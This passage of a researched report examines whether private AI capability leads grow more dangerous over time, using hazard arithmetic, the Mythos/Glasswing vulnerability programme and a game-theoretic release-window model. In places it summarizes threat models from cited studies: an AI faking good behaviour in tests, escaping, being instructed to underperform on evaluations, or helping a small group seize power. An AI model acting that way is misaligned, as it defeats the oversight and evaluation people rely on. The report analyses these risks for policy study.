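# Does a privately held capability lead become more destabilizing the longer it lasts?

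## What a private lead is and how its danger could change with time

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. He worked with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they offer the public.

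A capability lead is the gap between what one actor can do and what the next best actor can do. The lead is private when the holder does not share the capability. Governments have held such leads in weapons and codebreaking, and private firms now hold them in AI. A common worry is that pressure builds the longer one party keeps a large advantage to itself, until a government takes the capability over, someone uses it to seize power, or it leaks.

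A lead can be measured in time or in ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one score for each model. Using these scores, it found that since January 2026 the best models anyone can download had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or by 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A company's lead over its rivals also differs from its internal-public gap, the difference in capability between its best internal model and the best model the public can use. Brinton calculated in *If it's not safe for the public* that Anthropic's gap averaged about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. If OpenAI had an equally strong unreleased model during those months, Anthropic's lead was zero despite that gap.

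A privately held capability can help its holder build the next lead if the holder uses it rather than only keeping it secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Anthropic did this in 2026 with a system it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks that the model carries out on its own, while the company had no plans to release it.

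### Exclusive leads and concealed leads

A capability is exclusive if others lack it and concealed if others do not know about it. After August 1945 the American atomic bomb was exclusive but not concealed, because no other state could build one and everyone knew what it had done to Hiroshima. A secret method of breaking an enemy's codes is both exclusive and concealed, and it has to stay concealed because an enemy who learns of it will change the codes.

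Whether outsiders know that a capability exists determines who can act on it. If it is secret, governments cannot demand it and thieves will not look for it, but nobody else can prepare a defence against it, and no court or legislature can ask what the holder is doing with it.

A capability can stop being secret while only its developer has it. In March 2026 Anthropic left a draft blog post about Mythos, a model it had not yet announced, in a data store that anyone could search. The company blamed "human error" and closed the store after Fortune (2026) told it of the leak. Outsiders learned from the draft that Mythos existed, but they did not get the model itself.

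Rivals may also know only part of the truth about a lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside review of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for risk, could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival who reads the review learns that Anthropic has something worth having, but not how to build it. That may be uncomfortable for the holder, which has given others a motive to catch up or break in while withholding the facts that might have calmed them.

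### Co-option, seizure and diffusion

Co-option occurs when a government or other powerful body takes control of how the capability is used, while the company holding it stays in place with its name and staff. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that AI companies merge with future government projects or come under partial state control, and they expect many of the concerns about internal deployment to remain if that happens.

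Seizure is cruder. Someone takes the capability by force or by theft of control, or uses it to take political power. That someone could be an outsider, a faction within the organisation, or the holder itself. Stix and colleagues describe how a company's AI systems could speed up its AI research so much that the company gains enough power, undetected, to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* gives a nearer-term example of the same imbalance, quoting Kelsey Piper's remark that a private company now had very powerful zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Possessing such exploits is not seizure, but seizure would need means of this sort.

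Diffusion means that others gain the capability, through a leak, theft, independent discovery or release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) lists some near misses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal xAI models. Independent discovery doesn't require a security lapse, since a competent rival working on the same problem may solve it.

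Unlike the other items on this list, diffusion can also end the danger. When a company releases a model to everyone, its private lead over the public disappears, and so does the reason to co-opt or seize that lead. AI Frontiers called the months between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release a possible "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use the strongest models to find and repair software flaws before attackers had the same tools. The effect of diffusion therefore depends on timing. A release after such repairs may pass without incident, but if a hostile state steals the same model on its first day, the theft could create a second private lead before anyone is ready for it.

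In this report, a private lead is "destabilizing" to the extent that it raises the chance of a sudden, contested change in who holds power. Co-option isn't always sudden or contested. For example, a legislature might place a model under public control after a year of hearings, with the company's consent. Mills attributes several of the AI industry's most alarming safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An incident like that can do great damage without changing who holds power, so it also isn't necessarily destabilizing in this sense.

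### Monthly risk and cumulative risk

People who say a lead becomes more dangerous with time may have either of two risks in mind. Monthly risk, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that the lead ends badly this month, given that it has not done so yet. Cumulative risk is the chance that the lead has ended badly by a given date.

Suppose the monthly risk is a constant 2%. The lead then has a 98% chance of surviving any one month and a 78.5% chance of surviving a year (0.98^12). The cumulative risk is therefore 21.5% after one year and 38.4% after two, even though every month is equally dangerous. A historian who counted bad endings would find more by the second anniversary than by the first, and might wrongly conclude that leads become more dangerous as they age.

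The same method works when the monthly risk changes. Write h₁ for the risk in the first month, h₂ for the risk in the second, and so on:

cumulative risk after n months = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

In an invented example, one lead's monthly risk starts at 1.0% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month, reaching 3.3% in month 24. Another lead's risk starts at 3.3% and falls by the same amount each month, to 1.0%.

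| Monthly risk | Month 1 | Month 24 | Cumulative risk, one year | Cumulative risk, two years | Risk during year two for a lead that survived year one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.0% | 2.0% | 21.5% | 38.4% | 21.5% |
| Rising | 1.0% | 3.3% | 17.1% | 40.7% | 28.4% |
| Falling | 3.3% | 1.0% | 28.4% | 40.7% | 17.1% |

The rising and falling cases reach the same total after two years because they multiply the same 24 numbers in opposite orders. Someone who knew only that total couldn't tell which case applied, but the two cases call for opposite decisions. If the monthly risk is rising, a holder who got through the first year safely faces a 28.4% risk in the second and has good reason to end the lead soon. If it is falling, the riskiest months have already passed.

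These figures assume that the lead lasts the full two years unless something goes wrong, but many leads will end sooner because a rival catches up or the company releases the model. Suppose that each month brings a 2% chance of a bad ending and an 8% chance of a harmless one. The cumulative risk of a bad ending is then 14.4% after one year and 18.4% after two, and it can never exceed 20%, because four in five leads end harmlessly. Fast-moving competition therefore limits the total risk even if it doesn't make any single month safer.

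A single monthly figure also combines different risks. Each new employee with access might leak the capability, which raises the risk of diffusion. As rivals build their own versions, there is less to gain from seizing the original, so the risk of seizure falls. If one risk rises by half a percentage point and the other falls by the same amount, the total stays the same even though the dangers the holder has to guard against have changed.

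### Three versions of the claim

The strong claim is that monthly risk rises, so a lead that has survived two years is more likely to end badly in the next month than it was in its first month. The weak claim is that only cumulative risk rises. A third claim is that the eventual shock is larger the longer the lead has lasted, whatever happens to monthly risk.

The weak claim is true of any risk that lasts. A house is more likely to burn down at some point in fifty years than in ten, even if it never becomes more flammable. The weak claim is a fair reason to avoid keeping a dangerous lead for no purpose, but it gives no reason to think that age itself makes the lead worse. The dispute is over the strong claim and the claim about larger shocks.

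The chance of a bad ending and the damage it would cause can move in opposite directions. If the monthly chance falls from 2% to 1% over a year while the damage triples, the expected damage per month (the chance multiplied by the damage) rises by half. Someone who looked only at the odds would conclude that the lead had become safer.

Part of the case for larger shocks in AI is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), that as progress speeds up, the same gap in calendar time will represent a much larger gap in capability. Epoch AI's averages of four months and 8 points come to about 2 points a month, so if models improved twice as fast, a four-month lead would equal a gap of 16 points.

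That argument requires progress to accelerate, which doesn't happen just because a lead gets older. Progress can also be uneven, in ways that elapsed time alone would not predict. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described how an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function obey it. The best earlier figure was 41.6%. About three months later, Alpöge and Claude had the full proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the communities around the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib had verified it. Yet Axios noted that the improvement from Anthropic's Mythos 5 to Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

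There are three broad views of how a lead's danger changes with its duration. The first is that the danger grows, because whoever is furthest ahead is best placed to pull further ahead, and the motives to capture, steal or misuse the lead strengthen as it widens. The second is that the danger shrinks, because rivals catch up and defenders repair the weaknesses that made the capability so powerful. The third is that the danger depends on how large the lead is, how fast it is growing and who knows about it, rather than on how long it has lasted. On this view, a huge lead that became public within the past week can be more dangerous than a small one held for ten years.

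## The view that the danger grows

The case that a private lead becomes more dangerous with age has five steps:

1. The prize grows, because the holder uses the capability to build a stronger one.
2. More people learn that the lead exists and what it is worth.
3. Outsiders keep preparing for the capabilities they can see, so they are less and less ready for the real ones.
4. Attempts to take over, steal or misuse the capability therefore become likelier from month to month.
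5. When the lead does end, the shock is larger than it would have been earlier.

Different writers defend different steps of this argument. Most focus on how large a lead might become, and its age matters to them because growth takes months. If the danger comes only from growth, it would stop rising once the lead stopped growing, however long the holder kept the capability afterwards.

### How a lead could feed itself

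Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which an AI company uses its best model for AI research, the research produces a better model, and the company then uses that one. They illustrate it with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. They start from an estimate that efficiency triples each year, so that a company can match last year's result with a third of the computing power, and suppose that an internal model raises the company's yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. Because the gains compound, this would double the rate of progress, not triple it as they say, and the company would make a year's worth of progress in six months.

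After t years the company's efficiency has multiplied by 9^t and its rival's by 3^t. Extending the example to three years gives these figures:

| Time | Holder | Rival | Holder's advantage | Advantage if the rival gets an equally good research model after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9× | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| 2 years | 81× | 9× | 9× | 3× |
| 3 years | 729× | 27× | 27× | 3× |

The advantage triples every year if the rival never gets such a model, but stays at threefold if it does, even though the lead has lasted just as long.

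A leader could also act to stop rivals from catching up. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to take over a country, suggests that a company with a large enough lead could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their projects. A government that merged all advanced AI work into one project could gain a lead of many years. How long a lead lasts matters because lobbying and buying chips are slow, and a lead that closes in four months leaves little time for either.

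Patel argues that companies will have less and less reason to share their models. To release a model, a company has to build filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and train the model for jobs such as slide design that contribute nothing to AI research. A company racing to improve its own models would rather skip this work. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes some of Patel's evidence, which comes from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use made up roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic is evidently relying more on its own models, though the figure doesn't measure how much this speeds up its research.

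A stronger model also isn't automatically more worth stealing. One reader made this objection in a comment on *speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about whether a company could hide a burst of very fast, AI-driven progress. The reader argued that returns to intelligence often diminish, and that cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. If so, a company with a lead could triple its efficiency advantage while giving others little more reason to steal from it.

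### Who finds out

Any secret can leak through the employees who know it. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.01% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. With n people, the monthly risk of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999^n, or 1.0% for 100 people and 9.5% for 1,000. If the number stays at 100, the monthly risk stays at 1.0% for as long as the lead lasts.

The number of people who know the secret tends to rise even when the staff doesn't grow, because people who leave still remember it. A project with 100 staff that replaces 20 of them each year will have told 200 people after five years, and its monthly risk of a leak will have doubled to 2.0%. The lead therefore becomes riskier with time, though the effect is weaker in a fast-moving field, where someone who left three years ago knows only about an obsolete system.

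AI could also reduce the number of people involved. The forum post predicts that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and that the company could monitor everything those workers did and erase their memories. If an employee did speak out, the public might dismiss the claim as more AI hype. However, satellites can photograph the data centres, foreign spies would be looking, and the company would have to persuade investors to pay for something it couldn't show them. The post concludes that such secrecy is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

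If news of the capability spreads, outsiders should be better able to prepare for it, which sits uneasily with the claim that their preparations rest on a mistaken picture of the world. Both claims can hold only if knowledge is partial or uneven, so that thieves and rival states know enough to want the capability while banks, hospitals and legislators know too little to defend against it.

### What outsiders prepare for

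Anyone can follow progress in released models by using them, but Stix and colleagues argue that progress inside a company could go unnoticed. If the gains came from better software, the company wouldn't need the extra chips and data centres that have alerted outsiders in the past. They also doubt that the usual checks on corporate power would work, since regulators act slowly and unions have little leverage over a company whose workers are mostly AI systems.

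Most of this argument depends on the capability getting stronger in secret, but bad preparation can accumulate even if the capability doesn't improve. If a government secretly finds a way to break a widely used cipher, each month that others keep using the cipher adds to the messages the government can read, even if its method stays the same. If someone then steals the method, far more messages are exposed when the secret is ten years old than when it is new. Of all the steps in the argument, this one depends most directly on how long the lead lasts, though it applies only while the lead is concealed.

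Delayed AI releases produce a different kind of shock. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* predicts that progress will look continuous inside AI companies and discontinuous outside them. By the efficiency figures above, a company that releases a model every six months delivers a 1.7-fold gain with each release if efficiency improves threefold a year, and a threefold gain if it improves ninefold. If the company waits a full year at the faster rate, the public gets a ninefold gain at once. Waiting makes the jump larger only because the models keep improving in the meantime.

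### Who would try to take it

Forethought explains how a private lead could let a small group seize power. If everyone had equally capable AI, a small group would struggle to take over a country, because others could use the same tools to stop it. Exclusive access removes that check. Rising costs, faster progress among the leading developers and government-led mergers could leave the best AI with one or a few projects. Within each project, access could then narrow to a handful of executives or officials. A chief executive could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring by arguing that it speeds up work, and fewer employees would be left to object once AI systems do the research. The group could use the AI to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a conventional coup. It could also instruct the model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

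Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. It considered such AI well beyond the systems of April 2025. Its argument depends on how large the capability gap is and how few people hold the lead, so a group that gained a decisive advantage overnight would be as dangerous as one that took three years to gain it. Forethought suspects that many potential usurpers are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to have the means. A longer lead gives them more opportunities, but if the monthly risk stays constant, only the cumulative risk rises. Research on past coups might show whether plotters also get better at seizing power over time.

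People outside the company have motives too. Conspirators who lacked such a model could put pressure on whoever controls access to it, win over the company's managers or get one of their own people hired. Foreign states could steal it. AI Frontiers argues that internal models become much more valuable to thieves once the models can do AI research, because the thief gets a researcher that can work without rest as well as a product. Saboteurs also gain more, since a corrupted model can pass its flaws on to the models it helps to train.

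These incentives are stronger for more capable models. Yet AI Frontiers also points out that a state that wants to reach the front of the field has to steal a model while it is new. By that reasoning, a privately held model becomes less attractive to steal every month. Security may improve over the same period. AI Frontiers stresses that companies can't buy good security quickly, and notes that Google rated its protection of Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, at the second of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. The fifth level is meant to withstand the world's most skilled attackers. A company may therefore be most vulnerable to theft just after it builds a model worth stealing.

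METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that theft and misuse by insiders are possible as soon as a company has a powerful model, even if the company never releases it. This is a good reason to worry about private leads from the start, but it gives no reason to expect the danger to grow the longer a lead lasts.

### The case against delaying release

If a private lead helps its holder extend it, withholding a model for safety could be more dangerous than releasing it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this case. By then, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public, and the US government had restricted two other models.

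The post describes two kinds of takeover, one by an AI with goals that no human shares and one by an AI that serves a single person or a small group. Both follow the same course. A company uses an AI internally for research, and that AI builds a stronger one, which the company either releases or sets to work on the next. A new AI's goals depend on the AI that built it. If the builder's goals were bad, safety checks just before release come too late, even though that seems the natural time for them, since an AI with the power to take over would do so after its release. They come too late because by then there are many pressures to release the new AI. It may fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, and competition makes its owner eager to use it. If the owner still doesn't release it, the AI may escape or somebody may steal it.

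While a release is delayed, the public knows less about what AI can do and reacts later, power stays in fewer hands, and safety researchers work with weaker tools. The author guesses that giving access only to selected researchers, officials and businesses would lose most of the benefits of a full release.

The author concedes that holding back the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, probably lowers the risk in the short term. Over roughly one to five years, the effect is unclear because release also lets more defenders prepare. Beyond five years, delay is probably harmful. The best protection against misuse might even be to keep the gap wide permanently, so that defenders always have much better AI than attackers. That would be expensive and take discipline, and a single sudden release would catch everyone unprepared.

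Release also gives rivals a research tool. They can use the model to automate their own work or train their models on its output, which narrows the lead but speeds up the whole field. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but guesses that the benefits still outweigh it. Companies could reduce the problem by blocking the use of released models for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

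The author thinks delaying release is fine if the company also slows down development and internal use. If a model can do most or all of AI research, the author would like the company to release it before using it for that research. The worry is therefore about the use of the model, since one that sat unused for a year could still escape or be stolen but wouldn't be building its successor.

Patel has turned the idea into a proposed rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first. Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards with ordinary users has even less reason to trust them while the model builds its successor. AdamYedidia found this very convincing overall, but was less sure that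 a trouble-free release would be much evidence that the model was safe for that more dangerous job. Anthropic partly agrees. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills. Mills's sources described a debate inside the AI companies about whether to stop releasing their best models altogether.

### What the view predicts

The strong claim, that monthly risk rises with a lead's age, is true only if leads that are not growing also become riskier. Testing it requires comparing leads of similar size and growth. If only growing leads become riskier, growth explains the pattern, and a holder could avoid the extra danger by not building on the capability.

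If this view is right, leaks should become more frequent as more people learn the secret, and thieves should go after old leads at least as eagerly as new ones. A capability that stayed hidden for ten years should do more harm when it comes out than an equally powerful one that stayed hidden for ten weeks. In AI, companies that use their best models for research should pull further away from rivals with each generation. If rivals keep catching up within a few months, the value of the lead isn't growing in the way the argument requires.

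In one early case, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues, and the lead ended in a product launch. This case counts only slightly against the view, because GPT-4 was far too weak to run the research loop that is supposed to make a lead grow. A much harder test would be a capability that its holder kept and improved for years while outsiders knew of it and wanted it. If most such leads ended with rivals quietly catching up, that would be strong evidence against the view.

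## The view that the danger shrinks

A private lead may also become less dangerous with time. As rivals develop the same capability, the original loses value and there is less reason to seize it. Defenders can also use the time before the capability spreads widely to repair the weaknesses it would let attackers exploit.

A lead decays even if its holder does nothing, but protection requires someone to use the available time. Fast decay also leaves defenders less time, so evidence for the argument from decay can count against the argument from protection.

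### How a lead loses its value

Suppose conspirators need three months to take control of a company's best AI model, and rivals will match that model in four. The conspirators would have it to themselves for one month. If they took a month longer, their opponents would have an equally good model by then. Forethought's fears about coups depend on exclusive access, so each rival that catches up removes part of the danger.

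Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose existence leaked in March 2026, shows how quickly a lead can shrink. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, it estimated that rivals would need six to 18 months to release one with similar hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within a month. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had run each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that no model before Mythos had completed. Mythos completed it three times and GPT-5.5 twice. On the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

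The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* summarises the institute's explanation that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any company that builds a good enough general model will get the ability too, and Anthropic can't prevent that by withholding Mythos.

Anthropic seems to have kept a larger lead in the ability that worried it most, finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a LessWrong forum post by a former penetration tester, cites ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos achieved the most serious kind of attack on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. A commenter added that the UK institute's original Mythos results came from an early version, which seemed notably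 weaker than the one Anthropic launched.

When one company catches up with another, others do not always benefit. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations, while OpenAI put strict guardrails on its public models and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. The gap between the two companies had narrowed considerably, but both were still ahead of the public. Two holders are safer than one because either could help resist misuse of the other's model. But if a government took control of both, the public would still lack equivalent tools.

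Decay also applies only to a particular model. If the leading company replaces that model before rivals match it, its lead could stay as large as before.

### Whether Mythos was unique

In April 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier questioned how much of a lead Anthropic had in the first place. "There's no reason to believe that Mythos Preview is unique," he wrote in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security. OpenAI had just announced a restricted hacking model of its own, and the security company AISLE had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Anthropic had also not disclosed how often Mythos raised false alarms, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its successes were typical.

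The AISLE tests were narrower than that summary suggests. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE took two of the flaws in Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code and showed it to small models with some context. All eight models spotted the simpler flaw, a 17-year-old bug in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully explained the subtler flaw, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. When AISLE showed six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, only one correctly identified it as safe in all three attempts. Fort acknowledges the tests don't show that public models can find such a flaw and build a working attack on their own.

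Semgrep, another security company, gave models the files containing the two flaws, without hints, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. None of them found either flaw, according to the LessWrong post. But AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models then found the FreeBSD flaw while searching a whole codebase with AISLE's purpose-built scanning system.

In May, Mythos found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Fort wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post that AISLE's system later found six more that Mythos had missed. AISLE sells security software and benefits from the idea that Mythos is replaceable. According to the post, Schneier apparently advises the company.

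Skilled companies could therefore already match part of what Mythos did by combining weaker models with their own expertise, but they had not shown that they could match its ability to build attacks. So there was less reason to steal Mythos for finding ordinary flaws than the announcement implied, but there was still a reason to steal it for building working attacks on well-defended software.

### What defenders did with the time

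Anthropic announced Project Glasswing together with Mythos Preview, giving selected organisations early access so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

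Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got the clearest result. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that its engineers fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found, and shipped the fixes in Firefox 150 before the public could use the model. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148.

Mozilla also explains why time should favour defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months looking for it, while a defender has to find them all. Making flaws easier to find reduces that advantage. Firefox contains a finite number of flaws, and an elite human researcher could have found every one that Mythos had found. If engineers remove flaws faster than they introduce new ones, each month of delay leaves fewer for an attacker to use. Mozilla's one reservation is that AI-written code could become too complex for people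 to understand, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as engineers remove old ones.

Repairs elsewhere have been much slower. By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had separately scanned open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

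By November 2, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 open-source projects, with 629 known patches, or about one in eight. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes against 37,966 findings. In the preceding two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

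According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the 217 are flaws that Anthropic's public ledger lists as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made quietly to their own products. These organisations have the most staff to fix flaws, so the public figures probably understate how much protection Glasswing has provided.

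Even so, the backlog is dangerous. Anyone who stole the list of unpatched flaws would have thousands of places to start an attack without needing Mythos. Until repairs catch up with discoveries, a programme meant to protect people also creates this risk.

### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a mathematical model of the choice that Anthropic faced. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others then respond. The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week:

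1. The AI company chooses a release window, the number of weeks during which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is a public release. The company can also choose an embargo, which withholds the model from both sides for the whole game.
2. That choice determines whether each side works with the new model or the previous one in any given week.
3. Each week, the defender and the attacker can each attempt one step on one software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or can study a shipped patch to work out what it repairs.
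4. Once the exploit is ready, the attacker can use it every week. Each use does one unit of damage, multiplied by the share of users who haven't installed the patch.
5. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find the result when both sides play as well as they can. The defender's welfare is the expected damage, counted as a negative number, minus a small cost for the defender's work.
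6. The company picks the window with the highest payoff:

payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld from the attacker)

An AI model enters the game as a capability vector, a list of five numbers between 0 and 1:

κ = (discovery, exploit generation, reverse engineering, patch generation, patch testing)

Each number is the chance that one week's attempt at that step succeeds. These are the values for Opus 4.6 and its more capable successor:

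| Model | Discovery | Exploit generation | Reverse engineering | Patch generation | Patch testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Mythos improves every step, but it nearly doubles the chance of building an exploit while raising the chance of writing a patch by less than a third.

A step with success chance κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks to get a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks to ship a patch, where the final 1 is the week spent shipping it. The same arithmetic gives the other cases for a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's option of studying the patch:

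| Who has Mythos | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (public release) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Neither (embargo) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Defender only (release window) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

The defender finishes first only when the attacker has the weaker model. In the full game, Landolt and colleagues found that upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's welfare, which went from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and the attack frequency fell to 0.26.

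Withholding a model from both attackers and defenders gives defenders no head start, because both sides keep their old capabilities. The attacker gets a working exploit later than after a public release, but the patch is also delayed and still arrives after the exploit. Waiting helps only if defenders get access during the wait. A company that keeps a model for its own use, as Anthropic did with Model 2, does not help outside defenders in this way unless it shares what the model finds.

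The best window for Mythos was 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with only one. Compared with a public release, the 24-week window improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 and cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues set the cost of delay at 0.05 a week, so this window costs the company 1.2. A 48-week embargo would cost it 2.4 and give defenders no head start. A longer window therefore eventually adds more cost than protection.

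The exact window lengths deserve little confidence. Landolt and colleagues estimated the five capabilities indirectly, by having GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate each number from published test results. When they varied the estimates at random to reflect the experts' disagreements, a release window remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the pair of models. But the same language model played all five experts, so they may share errors that their disagreements don't reveal. The paper also assumes how much is lost through delay, and a larger loss makes the best window shorter.

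The game also covers only one generation of models and leaves out competition between AI companies, so the attacker stays at the old level until the company decides otherwise. But GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on some tests less than a month into what should have been a 24-week window. OpenAI's guardrails may have kept much of that ability from attackers, in which case the window stayed partly open, but Anthropic had no control over those guardrails.

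The defender in the game faces at most three flaws, while open-source maintainers face thousands. Landolt and colleagues found that the chances of writing and testing a patch affected the defender's welfare most, which fits Glasswing's experience. A long window would do little to help a volunteer who has no time to repair the flaws Mythos has already found.

### Defenders as a privileged group

If a company gives a powerful capability only to chosen defenders, those defenders have a private lead of their own. Schneier's essay objects that one private company was deciding which critical systems to protect first, with no say for people who use other systems. It adds that 50 companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. Mythos probably works best on widely used software like the software in its training data, so its large early partners were well placed to benefit. Makers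 of medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software had more reason to worry, because an attacker who knew those systems well could supply the expertise that Mythos lacked.

A patch protects people who never had access to the model. Anyone who updates Firefox, for example, gets Mozilla's 271 fixes. The partners' advantage therefore shrinks as they share their fixes, though it wouldn't if they used Mythos to collect exploits. They also use the model through cloud services, so a dishonest employee could misuse it but would have no copy to steal.

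A wider group of defenders also makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, argues that access should spread among the companies that maintain software rather than stay hidden within governments. Those companies almost always want to fix flaws, while governments defend their own systems but sometimes keep flaws secret for spying or attacks. Ball notes that Mythos could help a company such as Microsoft find and fix a flaw that the US government had been saving for its own use.

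According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the White House at first refused to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos, citing security risks, while the National Security Agency was reportedly using it. Such a delay can preserve a government's advantage while leaving most defenders no better prepared.

Access did widen later. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic began using the newer Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and gave them the findings, but not direct access to the model. By October it had replaced its separate programmes with three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating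 Is Still the Hard Part*.

These changes only partly answer the objection. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing then had about 200 partners. Sharing findings reaches more people at less risk, but Anthropic still decides who receives them.

### Evidence that would support this view

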